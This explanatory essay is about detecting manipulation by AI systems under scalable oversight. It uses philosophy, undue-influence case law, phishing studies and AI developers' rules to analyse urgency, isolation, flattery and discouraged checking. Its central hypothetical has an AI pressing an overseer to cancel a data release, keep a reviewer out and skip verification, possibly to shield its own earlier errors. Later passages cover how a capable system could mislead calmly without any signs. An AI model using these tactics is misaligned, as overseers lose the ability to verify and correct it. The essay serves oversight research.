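# Signs of manipulation in how a case is argued: urgency, isolation, flattery and discouraged checking

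## The problem of judging an argument you cannot check

People who supervise AI systems sometimes have to act on arguments they cannot verify. The system may know more about the subject than they do, or its case may rest on material too long and technical to read in the time available. In AI safety research, scalable oversight is the general problem of how a weaker overseer, whether a person or another AI system, can supervise a stronger AI system. Manipulation is one way this supervision can fail. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that manipulative AI-generated content could help systems evade oversight and control. An overseer who cannot test a claim can still observe how the system argues for it. Urging haste or secrecy, flattering the listener and giving reasons not to check have long been associated with manipulation among people.

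Suppose that a health agency uses an AI system to prepare datasets for publication, and that one member of staff, the overseer, must approve anything unusual. At two in the afternoon, the system tells the overseer to stop a release of patient records due at three. It says it has found a way to identify patients by name from the supposedly anonymous data. It adds that the overseer should not tell the colleague who usually reviews releases, because that colleague may have planted the weakness on purpose. The system offers a proof, but it is sixty pages of statistics, and the overseer has no time to go through it before the release.

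The overseer could receive this same message in two very different situations. The system may be right on every point, and an hour's delay will expose thousands of patients. Or the data may be sound, and the system may be trying to stop the release for another reason, such as to keep outside researchers from using the records to find errors in its earlier work.

### Content and manner

The overseer has two kinds of evidence. The first is the content of the case, meaning whether the proof is valid and the weakness exists. The second is how the system presses the case, here with a one-hour limit, a request to leave out the reviewer and advice to skip the proof.

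The philosopher Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, distinguishes direct from indirect justification for laypeople who must choose between two disagreeing experts. Many of an expert's statements are "esoteric", meaning that a novice cannot establish whether they are true. A novice who can follow the premises and see that they support the conclusion has direct justification for believing it. Otherwise, the novice may still have indirect justification, based on how each expert argues. If one expert rebuts every point and the other never rebuts any, the best explanation may be that the first knows more. Goldman is cautious about this inference, because well-coached witnesses and skilled debaters can seem better informed than they are.

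Unlike Goldman's novice, the overseer hears from only one speaker. The overseer may also already accept that the system has more expertise, and doubt only whether it is using that expertise honestly, which a fluent argument does not show. Goldman's other sources of evidence are more useful here: the agreement of further experts, appraisals of the speaker's competence, the speaker's interests and biases, and the speaker's track record. Even an overseer who knows no statistics can see that leaving out the reviewer removes the nearest second opinion, and that an hour is not long for looking into the rest.

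An overseer can learn less from an argument's content as the system's ability outgrows their own. Mathematics offers a current example, because its arguments are unusually explicit and its readers unusually careful. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 papers produced largely by an unreleased model. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) quotes a senior mathematician who found one of them so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have binned it. OpenAI withdrew three of the papers the next day over a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* describes an earlier round of AI proofs whose faults were hard to catch, even for specialists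 who were not limited to an hour. The models cited published results as stronger than they were, or buried a crucial mistake deep in a tedious calculation.

The content of an argument can sometimes still be useful to a reader who cannot check it personally. OpenAI also released many of its proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each logical step, so a reader can rely on such a proof without being able to follow it. Someone must still confirm that the formal statement is the one that matters. In the release case, a machine-checked proof might settle whether the records identify patients, but not whether a colleague planted the weakness.

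Experiments suggest that a single adviser's argument may do little to help non-experts judge a claim. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked people to choose between a true and a false statement about unfamiliar scientific and technical developments. In one condition, a single AI model argued sometimes for the true statement and sometimes for the false one. Accuracy went from 51.25% before the exchange to 48.75% after it, which is close to chance. When two copies of the model argued opposite sides, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found the same pattern with claims about COVID-19, where accuracy fell by 1.3% after people heard one adviser and rose by 6.9% after a debate. An AI overseer is not necessarily safer. In Carro and colleagues' experiments,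 the accuracy of Claude Sonnet 4, judging without a planted prior belief, fell from 84.38% to 76.56% after it heard a single stronger adviser.

A lone adviser can still persuade listeners, and AI systems are now very good at changing minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI was more persuasive than ordinary people, laypeople selected by tournament and elite debaters. None of the 275 human persuaders had an estimated effect above the AI's average. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) estimate that a weaker overseer's chance of success falls further as the overseen system gets stronger. An overseer may therefore be convinced by the sixty pages without being any better informed.

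### Persuasion, manipulation, deception, coercion

Persuasion, broadly, is any attempt to change what someone believes or does by communicating with them. Rational persuasion uses relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation is persuasion that bypasses or weakens a person's reasoning. Deception causes someone to believe something false. Coercion changes a person's options by threatening or imposing penalties until refusing becomes worse than complying.

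The release case can take any of these forms. The system uses rational persuasion if it names one patient from the anonymous records and shows the overseer how to repeat the identification in ten minutes. It uses deception if it reports a weakness that it knows does not exist, and coercion if it threatens to halt the agency's other work unless the overseer cancels the release. It can also manipulate the overseer without saying anything false. For example, it might find a real weakness in the morning but hold the news back until two o'clock so that the overseer has no time to think.

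Researchers classify deception somewhat differently. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) counts it as a special case of manipulation. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), which concerns AI agents influencing one another, treats deception as a separate process from persuasion because it corrupts the factual premises of a decision. It adds that deception, unlike persuasion, requires skill at working out what the target cannot independently verify. A deceiver might present sixty pages of statistics with a one-hour limit, but so might an honest system that had just made an awkward discovery.

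Ordinary usage is looser still. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) lists ten everyday tactics that people call manipulative, including inducing guilt, heightening a fear and making someone doubt her own judgement so that she relies on the manipulator's. Philosophers disagree about what, if anything, these tactics have in common. Real exchanges also mix the types. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of a fitness coach who cites good evidence for exercise and shames the client's body in the same session. An overseer should expect some messages to combine sound reasons with manipulative pressure.

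### Harm from the method and harm from the result

El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish two kinds of harm that influence can do. Outcome harm comes from the belief or action it produces. Process harm is the wrong done by the method itself, when it bypasses or overrides a person's ability to decide by reasoning.

Process harm and outcome harm can each occur without the other. Rational persuasion does no process harm, on their account, but it can still end badly. For example, someone may use good reasons to persuade a parent to serve a nutritious meal when neither of them knows that the child is allergic to an ingredient. Manipulation always does process harm, but it doesn't always do outcome harm. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) keep this division and specify that manipulation does outcome harm only if it succeeds and the resulting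 change is against the person's interests. They treat how often a model uses manipulative cues (its propensity) as a proxy for process harm, and how far people change their beliefs or behaviour after talking to it (its efficacy) as a proxy for outcome harm.

Suppose the weakness in the patient data is real, but the system invented the colleague's guilt to keep the decision simple. The overseer cancels the release and the patients are better off, but the system has still manipulated the overseer. Signs of manipulation are primarily evidence about how the system argued. They count against its conclusion only to the extent that systems with false conclusions use such methods more often.

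El-Sayed and colleagues count arguments as rational persuasion only if the audience can understand them, a condition that fits the release case closely. Reasons put in unintelligible technical terms, they say, veer into manipulation "masked as rational persuasion". A sixty-page proof that the overseer has no time to read does not give the overseer a reason in this sense, even if the proof is sound. The honest course for a system with such a proof would be to find some part that the overseer, or someone the overseer trusts, could test.

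The signs fall into four groups. Urgency is pressure to act before there is time to think or check. Isolation is an attempt to keep the overseer away from people who would normally have a say. Discouraged checking is any effort to talk the overseer out of testing the claim, for example by calling the test too slow, too difficult or unnecessary. Flattery and bias exploitation include praise, fear, appeals to what everyone else thinks and other devices that make agreement attractive but have no bearing on whether the claim is true. The message about the patient data contains the first three, and would contain the fourth if the system had added that only this overseer had the judgement to see the danger.

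### How much a sign is worth

No single sign proves manipulation, and how strongly a sign suggests it depends on a few quantities. Suppose a woman receives 200 messages in a year that appear to come from her bank, and ten of them are from fraudsters. She checks each message for one sign, whether it tells her to act the same day.

| | Fake | Genuine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells her to act today | 8 | 19 | 27 |
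| Does not | 2 | 171 | 173 |
| Total | 10 | 190 | 200 |

The base rate is the share of fakes before she considers any sign, 10 in 200, or 5%. Recall is the share of fakes that have the sign, 8 out of 10, or 80%. Precision is the share of messages with the sign that are fake, 8 out of 27, or about 30%. The other 19 are false positives, genuine messages that also have the sign, probably including the bank's own fraud alerts. The likelihood ratio is the share of fakes with the sign divided by the share of genuine messages with it, 80% divided by 10%, or 8. A sign with a ratio of 1 would be worthless, because it would appear equally often in both groups.

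A likelihood ratio of 8 is respectable evidence, yet most of the messages with this sign are genuine because genuine messages are so much more numerous. If fraudsters had sent 100 of the 200 messages, and the sign were as common in each group as before, it would appear in 90 messages, 80 of them fake. An overseer who notices urgency in an AI system's argument has to make the same calculation, usually without knowing how often the system manipulates or how often honest warnings are urgent.

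The overseer in the release case can therefore make two errors. The first is to be manipulated by a false story into canceling a sound release without telling the reviewer. The second is to dismiss a true warning because it resembles a false one. Real emergencies leave little time, and someone with good reason to suspect a colleague has good reason not to alert that colleague. A rule of refusing every urgent and confidential request would prevent the first error but guarantee the second whenever such a warning was true.

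The two errors are seldom equally harmful. The agency can reschedule a cancelled release, but it cannot recall patients' names once they are public, so here the second error looks worse. If the system had urged the overseer to publish within the hour, the first would look worse. For a given set of signs, an overseer who is quicker to suspect manipulation will make fewer errors of one kind and more of the other. An outside check, which tests the claim by a route the system does not control, can reduce both. In the release case, the overseer might call a statistician in another department, who could try to name a single patient from the records before three o'clock.

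## Why the manner of persuasion can count as evidence

When courts decide whether a person really agreed to something, one thing they consider is how the other side got the agreement. In contract law, undue influence means pressing someone so unfairly that a court will cancel the resulting agreement, even if nobody lied or made an unlawful threat. In *Odorizzi v. Bloomfield School District*, a dispute over a schoolteacher's resignation, the California appeal judge Fleming (1966) listed the usual signs of undue influence.

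### The teacher's resignation

Donald Odorizzi was an elementary school teacher with a contract for the following year. On June 10, 1964, police arrested him on charges of homosexual activity, then a crime in California. He signed a resignation the next day. By his account, he had just been questioned, booked and released on bail, and had not slept for forty hours, when the district superintendent and his school's principal came to his apartment. They said they had his best interests at heart and that he should resign at once, because there was no time to consult a lawyer. They said the district would suspend and dismiss him and publicize the arrest if he refused, but would keep it quiet if he resigned, and he could still find teaching work elsewhere. A court dismissed the criminal charges in July. In September he asked for his job back, and when the district refused, he sued.

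The trial court threw out his complaint without hearing evidence. On appeal, Fleming agreed that most of Odorizzi's grounds failed. The threat to begin dismissal proceedings was not duress, because the officials had a legal right and even a duty to begin them. There was no fraud either, because Odorizzi had not alleged that the officials knew anything they told him was false. But the complaint did describe undue influence, which Fleming defined as "persuasion which overcomes the will without convincing the judgment". It usually involves excessive pressure on a person who is less able than normal to resist. The weakness can be temporary, such as exhaustion or grief. Fleming added that extraordinary force used on a person of normal capacities makes the two sides just as unequal. An overseer facing a much more capable AI system is closer to this second case.

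Excessive pressure, or "overpersuasion", tends in Fleming's account to follow a pattern made up of seven elements:

1. The persuader raises the matter at an unusual or inappropriate time.
2. The parties conclude it in an unusual place.
3. The persuader insists on finishing at once.
4. The persuader puts extreme emphasis on the bad consequences of delay.
5. Several persuaders work on one person.
6. That person has no outside adviser present.
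7. The persuader says there is no time to consult a lawyer or financial adviser.

The pattern usually involves several elements, and no single one is enough. A court may call the persuasion excessive if a number of them are present together. Fleming was wary of going further, because people often regret bargains they made freely. A man who buys desert land after a glowing sales talk, expecting it to become another Palm Springs, cannot return it if no city develops there.

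Much of the list applies to the message about the patient records, with its one-hour limit and its request to leave out the usual reviewer. Nothing in a chat window corresponds exactly to an apartment, but a request that arrives outside the usual approval channel comes close. Several AI agents, or several copies of one, could easily act as multiple persuaders.

### Haste without a reason

The cases that Fleming cites show how a court draws a conclusion about the persuader from these circumstances. In *Moore v. Moore*, a man was shot dead on October 30 and buried on November 1. A day or two after the funeral, four members of his family persuaded his pregnant widow to sign over her whole share of his estate to his children from an earlier marriage. They could have waited weeks without harming anyone. The only reason the court could find for the hurry was that the relatives thought she would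 give in more readily then than after she had recovered from the shock. The court added that if they had another reason for choosing that day, they could probably explain it. They offered no explanation, and the court inferred that they had chosen the time because she was vulnerable.

In *Fyan v. McNutt*, a 1934 Michigan case, the persuader gave reasons for his deadline. Fyan, a real estate broker, held an option to buy Mrs. McNutt's land and hoped to sell it to the county for an airport. On July 25 he learned from the newspapers that the county would probably take the land by compulsory purchase instead. At one o'clock the next morning he arrived at her house with four other people and an agreement giving him 5% of whatever the county paid her. She protested at being woken and asked for time until the next day. He told her that he had to have the paper in Detroit by morning, that the airport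 plan would collapse unless she signed, and that she could not wait for outside advice. The Michigan Supreme Court held the agreement invalid and listed Fyan's anxiety about the weakness of his original option among the circumstances. He may well have been in a hurry, but only because of his own interest in the deal, which gave Mrs. McNutt no reason to sign before morning.

Fleming also described how the school district could have sought the resignation properly. A day or two after Odorizzi's release, the superintendent could have called him into the office during business hours, shown him the provisions on leave and suspension, and said that the district was considering written charges. The superintendent could then have mentioned resignation as an alternative and told Odorizzi to consult a lawyer if he wished and come back the next day. Odorizzi would have heard much the same facts, including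 the threat to his job, but Fleming wrote that, on the allegations in the complaint, he would never have resigned. If so, the facts alone were not enough to persuade him, and the officials got his signature through the timing, the rush and the lack of advice.

Fleming ruled only that the complaint, if true, described undue influence, and left the facts for trial. The doctrine concerns whether consent was real, and the persuader's claims may still be true. The officials may have been right that resigning was Odorizzi's best option. The seven elements are therefore direct evidence of process harm, but only indirect evidence that a claim is false.

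### Must manipulation be visible?

An observer could have seen or heard all seven of Fleming's elements. But some philosophers' definitions of manipulation allow for cases that leave no visible or audible sign.

The claim that manipulation is visible is easiest to defend if manipulation is a form of pressure that stops short of coercion. Marcia Baron, in *Manipulativeness* (2003), includes browbeating and wearing a person down among the main types of manipulation, along with deception and playing on emotions. Pressure has to reach its target to work, so the target will normally notice it, and so will anyone who later reads the transcript. Undue influence as Fleming describes it fits this account well. Quiet lies and carefully selected facts are also called manipulative, but they fit the account poorly because they put no pressure on anyone.

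On another family of accounts, manipulation bypasses or subverts reason. Cass Sunstein, in *Fifty Shades of Manipulation* (2015), counts influence as manipulative to the extent that it does not sufficiently engage people's capacity for reflection and deliberation. Such influence can be hidden, like an image that flashes by too quickly for conscious notice, or obvious, like a one-hour limit that leaves no time to reason. Moti Gorin, in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* (2014), objects that people can also manipulate by giving good reasons. On Gorin's view, a message containing only sound arguments could still be manipulative because of why the speaker chose it.

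Robert Noggle argues that a manipulator tries to put the target into a faulty mental state. *Manipulative Actions* (1996) compares beliefs, desires and emotions to levers with better and worse settings, and describes manipulation as trying to move them away from the settings the influencer regards as right. On this account, a system that believes the patients are in grave danger and frightens the overseer is trying to produce an appropriate fear, but a system that sends the same message while rating the danger as slight is manipulating. Because the messages are identical, only other evidence could reveal the difference, such as the system's private notes on how serious the weakness is. *Pressure, Trickery, and a Unified Account of Manipulation* (2020) extends the account from trickery, which leads people to a mistaken belief, desire or emotion, to pressure, which leads them to act against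 their own better judgment. Of the two, only pressure is likely to be plain from the transcript.

In *(Online) manipulation: sometimes hidden, always careless* (2022), Michael Klenk argues that manipulators are careless in the sense that they want their influence to work but do not choose their methods in order to reveal reasons to the target. This account is useful for AI systems because it doesn't require an intention to mislead. A model that has learned to say whatever wins approval could be careless in this sense. Carelessness may not be apparent in a single message, since a careless speaker will sometimes use a good argument because it works. It is easier to see over many conversations, for example if a system gives a nervous overseer frightening reasons and a vain overseer flattering ones for the same recommendation.

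*Online Manipulation* (2019), by Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, comes closest to denying that manipulation is visible. It defines manipulation as hidden influence on another person's decision-making, usually through some vulnerability in how that person decides. The target is not aware of the influence and could not easily become aware of it. If they are right, an overseer who notices the pressure is not, strictly speaking, being manipulated. Klenk rejects this condition, and ordinary guilt-tripping seems to support Klenk, because people often know that a relative is making them feel guilty and still give in. But even under the 2019 definition, the influence need only be hidden from the target, so a second reader with more time and nothing at stake may find it in the transcript.

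Only the pressure account comes close to requiring that manipulation have visible signs. On the other accounts, a message can read like honest advice and still be manipulative, so a list of signs cannot define manipulation.

### Why a false case needs the check not to happen

There is still reason to expect signs of manipulation, because manipulators and honest speakers have different incentives. If a claim is false and a check would expose it, the persuader can succeed only if nobody checks, the check comes too late, or the person checking misses the fault. If the claim is true, a check usually helps the persuader by convincing doubtful listeners. A manipulator therefore gains more than an honest speaker from preventing a check.

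Suppose an overseer who does not check accepts 60% of the cases they hear, whether true or false, while an overseer who checks accepts 95% of true cases and 10% of false ones. Suppose also that under a deadline, the check has only a 50% chance of finishing in time, and the overseer will not act until it is finished.

| Case | Accepted with a check | Accepted without one | Persuader's gain from preventing the check |
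|---|---|---|---|
| True, no deadline | 95% | 60% | −35 points |
| False, no deadline | 10% | 60% | +50 points |
| True, real deadline | 47.5% | 60% | +12.5 points |
| False, same deadline | 5% | 60% | +55 points |

Without a deadline, an honest system that discouraged checking would hurt its own case. But with a real deadline, even an honest system does slightly better if the overseer acts at once. A manipulator still gains much more from immediate action, but discouraging checking becomes a less reliable sign of manipulation.

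The deadline gives an honest speaker a reason to avoid a check only if it takes too long. The speaker still benefits from a quick check, or from a later one if the overseer can take a reversible step first. In the release case, the overseer could hold the records back for a day and ask the statistician to test the claim in the meantime. A system that was right about the weakness would lose nothing by this. If the system still objected, the three o'clock deadline could not explain why.

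Economists have used similar reasoning about sellers who can withhold facts but cannot lie about them. Paul Milgrom, in *Good News and Bad News* (1981), showed that a buyer who knows the seller has such information should treat silence as a sign that it is unfavorable. Sellers with good news will reveal it to avoid that inference, so only those with bad news stay silent. The court in *Moore* reasoned similarly about the relatives' missing explanation. Both inferences depend on disclosure being easy. A seller may stay silent about good products because testing them is expensive, and an honest AI system may fail to offer a check because no quick one exists.

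The argument has other limits. It applies only to a persuader that knows or suspects its case would fail a check. An AI system that is sincerely mistaken has no reason to avoid a check and may even ask for one, so the signs are little help in detecting honest error. A manipulator may also welcome a check that it expects to pass, perhaps because it has altered the records the checker will consult. The argument also supports flattery less well than the other signs. Urgency, isolation and discouraged checking all make a check less likely, but flattery leaves the statistician just as available and helps the manipulator only to the extent that a pleased overseer feels less need to call.

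A capable system might anticipate this and avoid showing the signs. But if it stops discouraging checks, overseers will check more often and its false cases will fail more often. This helps only an overseer who actually checks. *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's description of the values and behavior it wants from its Claude models, contains a related argument for firm rules. Anthropic generally prefers to cultivate judgment, but it favors clear rules where the lack of firm commitments would give others an incentive to manipulate. If an overseer checks every request of a certain kind, however persuasive, a manipulator has less to gain from applying pressure.

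### Honest pressure and calm deception

Honest people also use urgency and secrecy. A surgeon may tell a frightened patient that the operation has to happen tonight, and an employee who reports a crime at work may beg the listener to tell nobody. These examples are consistent with the functional argument, which is only that manipulators have more reason to use these methods. How much more reason they have depends on the setting. Among messages sent during real emergencies, urgency may be almost as common in honest messages as in manipulative ones, which would put its likelihood ratio close to 1.

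Honest emergencies also weaken the rule that several signs together count for more. Suppose a short deadline, warnings about the consequences of delay and a statement that there is no time for advice are each four times as common in manipulative cases as in honest ones. If the three occurred independently within each group, the combination would be 4 × 4 × 4, or 64, times as common in manipulative cases. But a real deadline tends to produce all three at once. If they always appeared together, the combination would still be only four times as common. Three of Fleming's seven elements closely match these signs. An unusual place or a group of persuaders adds more evidence, because a deadline alone does not explain why five people would come to someone's house.

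The persuader's explanation can help here, as it could have in *Moore*. A surgeon can say what will happen by morning if the patient waits, and another doctor can confirm it from the same scan. Fyan could have explained his hurry only by admitting that he might lose the deal. Manipulators can invent explanations, so an explanation is most useful when it gives the overseer something further to test.

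A calm and well-sourced case can mislead as well. Two days before the release, the system might send the overseer a balanced memo that recommends a second opinion and cites twelve studies accurately, but leaves out a thirteenth that would have changed the overseer's mind. The system sets no deadline and asks for no secrecy, and a reviewer who looks up every citation will find no errors. The functional argument does not predict any signs of manipulation here, because the system expects to pass the check that the overseer is likely to make. This is a practical worry because AI systems can persuade people with few of the usual cues.

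The law deals with this problem by keeping fraud separate from undue influence. Fleming explained that to plead fraud in California, a person must allege a misrepresentation, knowledge that it was false, an intention that the other side rely on it, justifiable reliance and resulting damage. Concealing a material fact can also count. To settle these points, a court has to examine the claims themselves and can't rely on the hour of the meeting or the number of people in the room. An overseer may be unable to examine the claims.

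For this reason, the absence of signs is weaker evidence than their presence. In the earlier example of the bank messages, a message that did not demand same-day action had only about a 1% chance of being fake, down from 5% before the woman looked. If more careful fraudsters had put the demand in only 2 of their 10 messages instead of 8, a message without it would have had about a 4.5% chance of being fake, barely below the original 5%.

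### Where current rules draw the line

Legislators and AI developers have also had to decide whether to judge manipulation by its method or by its results. The European Union's AI Act applies both tests. Since February 2025, Article 5 has banned AI systems that use subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones, under three conditions. The technique must have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behavior by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken. That decision must cause significant harm to them or to others, or be reasonably likely to. The Act's recitals, which explain its purpose, add that a company need not have intended the harm, and that common and lawful advertising practices are not in themselves manipulative in this sense.

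Article 5 is narrower than the law of undue influence in one respect. Odorizzi had to show that his consent was not real, but not that resigning would do him significant harm. An AI system that invented a colleague's guilt to make the overseer cancel a release would have manipulated the overseer, but it would be unlikely to breach Article 5 if the agency published the same records a day later. A separate part of the article bans exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a particular social or economic situation, again only where this is likely to cause significant harm. It does not mention exhaustion or bereavement, the weaknesses at issue in *Odorizzi* and *Moore*.

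Anthropic judges persuasion by its method, whether or not harm follows. Claude may appeal to a person's emotions or self-interest only where the appeal is "accurate and relevant", and it may not exploit psychological weaknesses. Claude could frighten the overseer about the patient records if the danger were real and bore on the decision, but praise for the overseer's unusual judgment would be irrelevant even if it were deserved. As in Noggle's account, a strong emotion is acceptable if it fits the facts. Both have the same drawback for an overseer, who may be able to see that an appeal is irrelevant but cannot tell whether it is accurate without checking the claim. Anthropic also treats influence that Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing as a warning sign, which is closer to the idea that manipulation is hidden.

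The red lines in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its public description of how its models should behave, rule out using the models for "targeted or scaled" manipulation or for undermining human autonomy. These red lines mainly concern what people do with the models. OpenAI revised the Spec on October 29, 2026. The commentator thezvi writes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that the revision leaves the red lines unchanged. The revised Spec also makes human agency one of its five central values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains this value as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

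Under the more specific guidance, the model should not tell people what it thinks they want to hear, Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*. It also should not covertly tailor its answers to what it knows about a user. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* gives the example of a committed Democrat asking about a Supreme Court decision, who should get both sides' arguments unless they have asked for a partisan view. According to passages that thezvi quotes, the model also should not privately decide what someone "really" wants. It may point out that a user could regret an angry email, but it should leave the decision to the user. The school officials did nearly the opposite. They told Odorizzi that they had his interests at heart, then left him no time to consider what those interests were.

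OpenAI's most important addition for overseers is a rule on human oversight that no developer or user can override. The Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026) reports that the model must not, directly or indirectly, hide or falsify relevant information, obstruct correction or evade monitoring. It must accept that its judgment can be wrong even when it is confident, and should raise disagreements through legitimate channels where they exist. Anthropic likewise asks Claude not to undermine appropriate human oversight, even if Claude is confident in its reasoning. A system that followed either company's rules could still send an urgent warning about the patient records, but being certain it was right would not justify working around the people overseeing it.

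These rules could make the signs more informative. Suppose that 80% of manipulative messages and 10% of honest ones discourage a check, which gives a likelihood ratio of 8. If training honest systems to welcome checks cut their figure to 2%, the ratio would rise to 40. Developers do train on these documents. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that Anthropic uses its constitution directly in training, including to rank possible responses. But both companies acknowledge that their models may not yet behave as described, and the same training could teach a manipulative system to avoid the signs without making it honest. If the share of manipulative messages that discourage a check also fell by a factor of five, to 16%, the ratio would return to 8, and most manipulative messages would reach the overseer without that sign.

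## Telling a real deadline from a manufactured one

Honest and manipulative systems may both tell an overseer to decide within the hour, so the overseer has to find out where the deadline comes from. A real deadline comes from an event that will happen whatever the persuader wants, such as a scheduled release or the closing of a court office, while the persuader sets a manufactured one. A shop may announce the last day of a sale it intends to continue, and the relatives in *Moore v. Moore* chose the day they wanted the widow's signature, though the customer and the widow could both have had more time.

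### What a short deadline does to judgment

People take in less of a message when they are short of time. Phishing emails, which imitate a trusted sender to obtain money or passwords, often exploit this. According to *Theoretical basis and occurrence of internet fraud victimisation*, a review of research on fraud victims, readers of these emails focus mostly on the urgent parts and tend to overlook the source, the grammar and the spelling.

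Hurried readers also rely more on first impressions. Many psychologists distinguish quick, intuitive thinking from slower reasoning, in which a person holds back the first reaction and gathers more information. A deadline can cut the slower reasoning short. The review describes a proposal that readers under time pressure give less weight to the quality of an argument and more to the apparent credibility of its source and the behavior of other people. An overseer with one hour to read sixty pages of statistics might then rely heavily on a general sense that the system is usually right.

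A deadline can also leave no time for an outside check, even if the overseer stays calm. Phishing experiments usually measure how well people judge an email just by looking at it, so they don't capture this effect and probably understate what an overseer loses by accepting a deadline.

Jones, Towse and colleagues (2019), in *Email fraud*, asked 224 university students and staff to judge 36 emails, half of them phishing. They gave one group five minutes for the whole task, or about eight seconds an email. The other group worked at its own pace and took 10 to 15 minutes. The main measure was d′ ("d-prime"), which shows how well a person can tell two kinds of item apart, whatever the person's general readiness to call an email fraudulent:

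d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of phishing emails the person catches, and the false alarm rate is the share of genuine emails the person wrongly calls phishing. The function z converts each share into a position on a normal curve. Someone who calls both kinds of email phishing equally often scores 0. The hurried group averaged 1.00 and the unhurried group 1.19. For a person with no leaning toward either answer, those scores correspond to judging about 69% and 72% of emails correctly. Cutting the time by half or more therefore led to about three more misjudged emails in a hundred, a real but small effect.

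Other experiments had similar results. *The role of cue utilization in the detection of phishing emails* (Sturman, Valenzuela and colleagues, 2023) reports two experiments, each with 191 people, in which people told phishing from genuine emails better when they had more time. *The impact of time pressure and type of fraud on susceptibility* (Lyu, Gao and Zhang, 2025) tested 170 people in China on a mixture of fraudulent and legitimate scenarios. Half had a time limit for each scenario, set at roughly the average time the others had taken. Those with the limit had an average d′ score of 1.70, against 2.49 for those without it. These totals appear to combine separate scores for two types of fraud, so they are not comparable with the scores in *Email fraud*. The paper also describes its rating scale inconsistently, so the size of the effect is somewhat uncertain.

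The time limit made people worse at spotting frauds that threatened a loss, such as a false accusation of money laundering, but had no significant effect on frauds that promised a gain. Lyu and colleagues suggest that people can quickly recognize an offer that is too good to be true but need longer to assess a threatened loss. If that is right, the message about the patient records is of the more dangerous type, because it warns of a serious loss and nothing about it is obviously absurd.

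People often skip even a very quick check. The eye-tracking study *Eyes on the Phish(er)* (2024) recorded 94 instances in which people fell for a phishing email because they trusted its sender. The person had spent more than two seconds on the sender's details in only 10 of these. Researchers afterwards asked 102 participants to circle anything suspicious in the four phishing emails each had received, and participants found something in all but 25 of the 408 cases. Most could recognize the evidence once told to look for it. An overseer may therefore do better with a fixed set of questions than with a general intention to be careful.

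Evidence from victims is harder to interpret. *Modeling Behavioral Signals in Job Scams* (2026) found that payments were heavily concentrated in encounters where the scammer had pressed for speed. This fits the experiments, but scammers may also start hurrying people who already seem about to pay. Every encounter in the comparison was a scam, so the result doesn't show how often honest recruiters hurry applicants.

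### Urgent wording can also make people wary

A message can demand a quick reply without limiting the reader's time. Experiments that vary only the wording have produced much less consistent results than experiments that impose a time limit.

Some studies have found that people are more likely to fall for phishing emails with urgent wording. In a 2018 study summarized in *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026), Williams, Hinds and Joinson found that employees clicked on simulated phishing emails more often when the emails contained urgency or authority cues, and authority had the stronger effect. The employees reported relying on other things, such as whether the sender was authentic. In *Exploring User Risk Factors and Target Groups for Phishing Victimization in Pakistan* (2025), average susceptibility on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.695 for emails with urgency cues and 0.529 for those without.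 The researchers tested this difference with Levene's test, which compares the spread of two sets of scores and not their averages, so the gap is weaker evidence than its very small p-value suggests.

Tornblad, Armstrong and colleagues, in *Unrealistic Promises and Urgent Wording Differently Affect Suspicion of Phishing*, expected urgent wording to help people recognize phishing. They showed 353 students 12 phishing and 12 legitimate emails, some of which demanded a response within 48 hours or less. The demand made no significant difference to how often students recognized phishing, but it did make them more suspicious of the legitimate emails. The researchers found the same pattern in both halves of a random split of the sample. The students were poor judges in general, labeling about 37% of the phishing emails and 33% of the legitimate ones as phishing. An overseer needs a warning sign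 that exposes fraudulent messages without casting doubt on honest ones, and urgency did the opposite in this experiment.

Interviews show the same division among readers. *Assessing AI-Generated vs. Human-Authored Spear Phishing SMS Attacks* (2024) interviewed 25 people about fraudulent text messages. Eight mentioned urgent wording. Two of them said it made them more likely to click, and six said it made them less likely. In *Engineered Persuasion* (2026), which tested personalized phishing emails written by language models, 52.4% of the comments that took a side on urgency were favorable and 47.6% were unfavorable. Some readers thought a deadline made the email more realistic, while others wondered why the sender was pressing them.

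The setting may explain part of the disagreement. *Falling for Phishing* (2021) found that people refused to click on urgent alerts about their bank or social media accounts, even when they felt the email was legitimate. The same people were not very cautious about emails connected with family, work or education, because they did not expect attacks to come that way. A message from an AI system that the overseer works with every day belongs in this less guarded category, so an overseer who deletes every urgent bank email may still act hastily on an urgent message from that system.

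### How often shops invent their deadlines

Online shops provide the best counts of false deadlines, because a researcher can wait for a deadline to pass and see what happens. In *Dark Patterns at Scale*, Mathur and colleagues (2019) used a crawler to search about 53,000 product pages on about 11,000 shopping sites for dark patterns, which are designs that steer or pressure users into choices they might not otherwise make. They found 393 countdown timers on 361 sites. The crawler returned to these sites every four hours for five days, and the researchers classed a timer as deceptive if it restarted with the same offer or if the offer was still valid after the time ran out.

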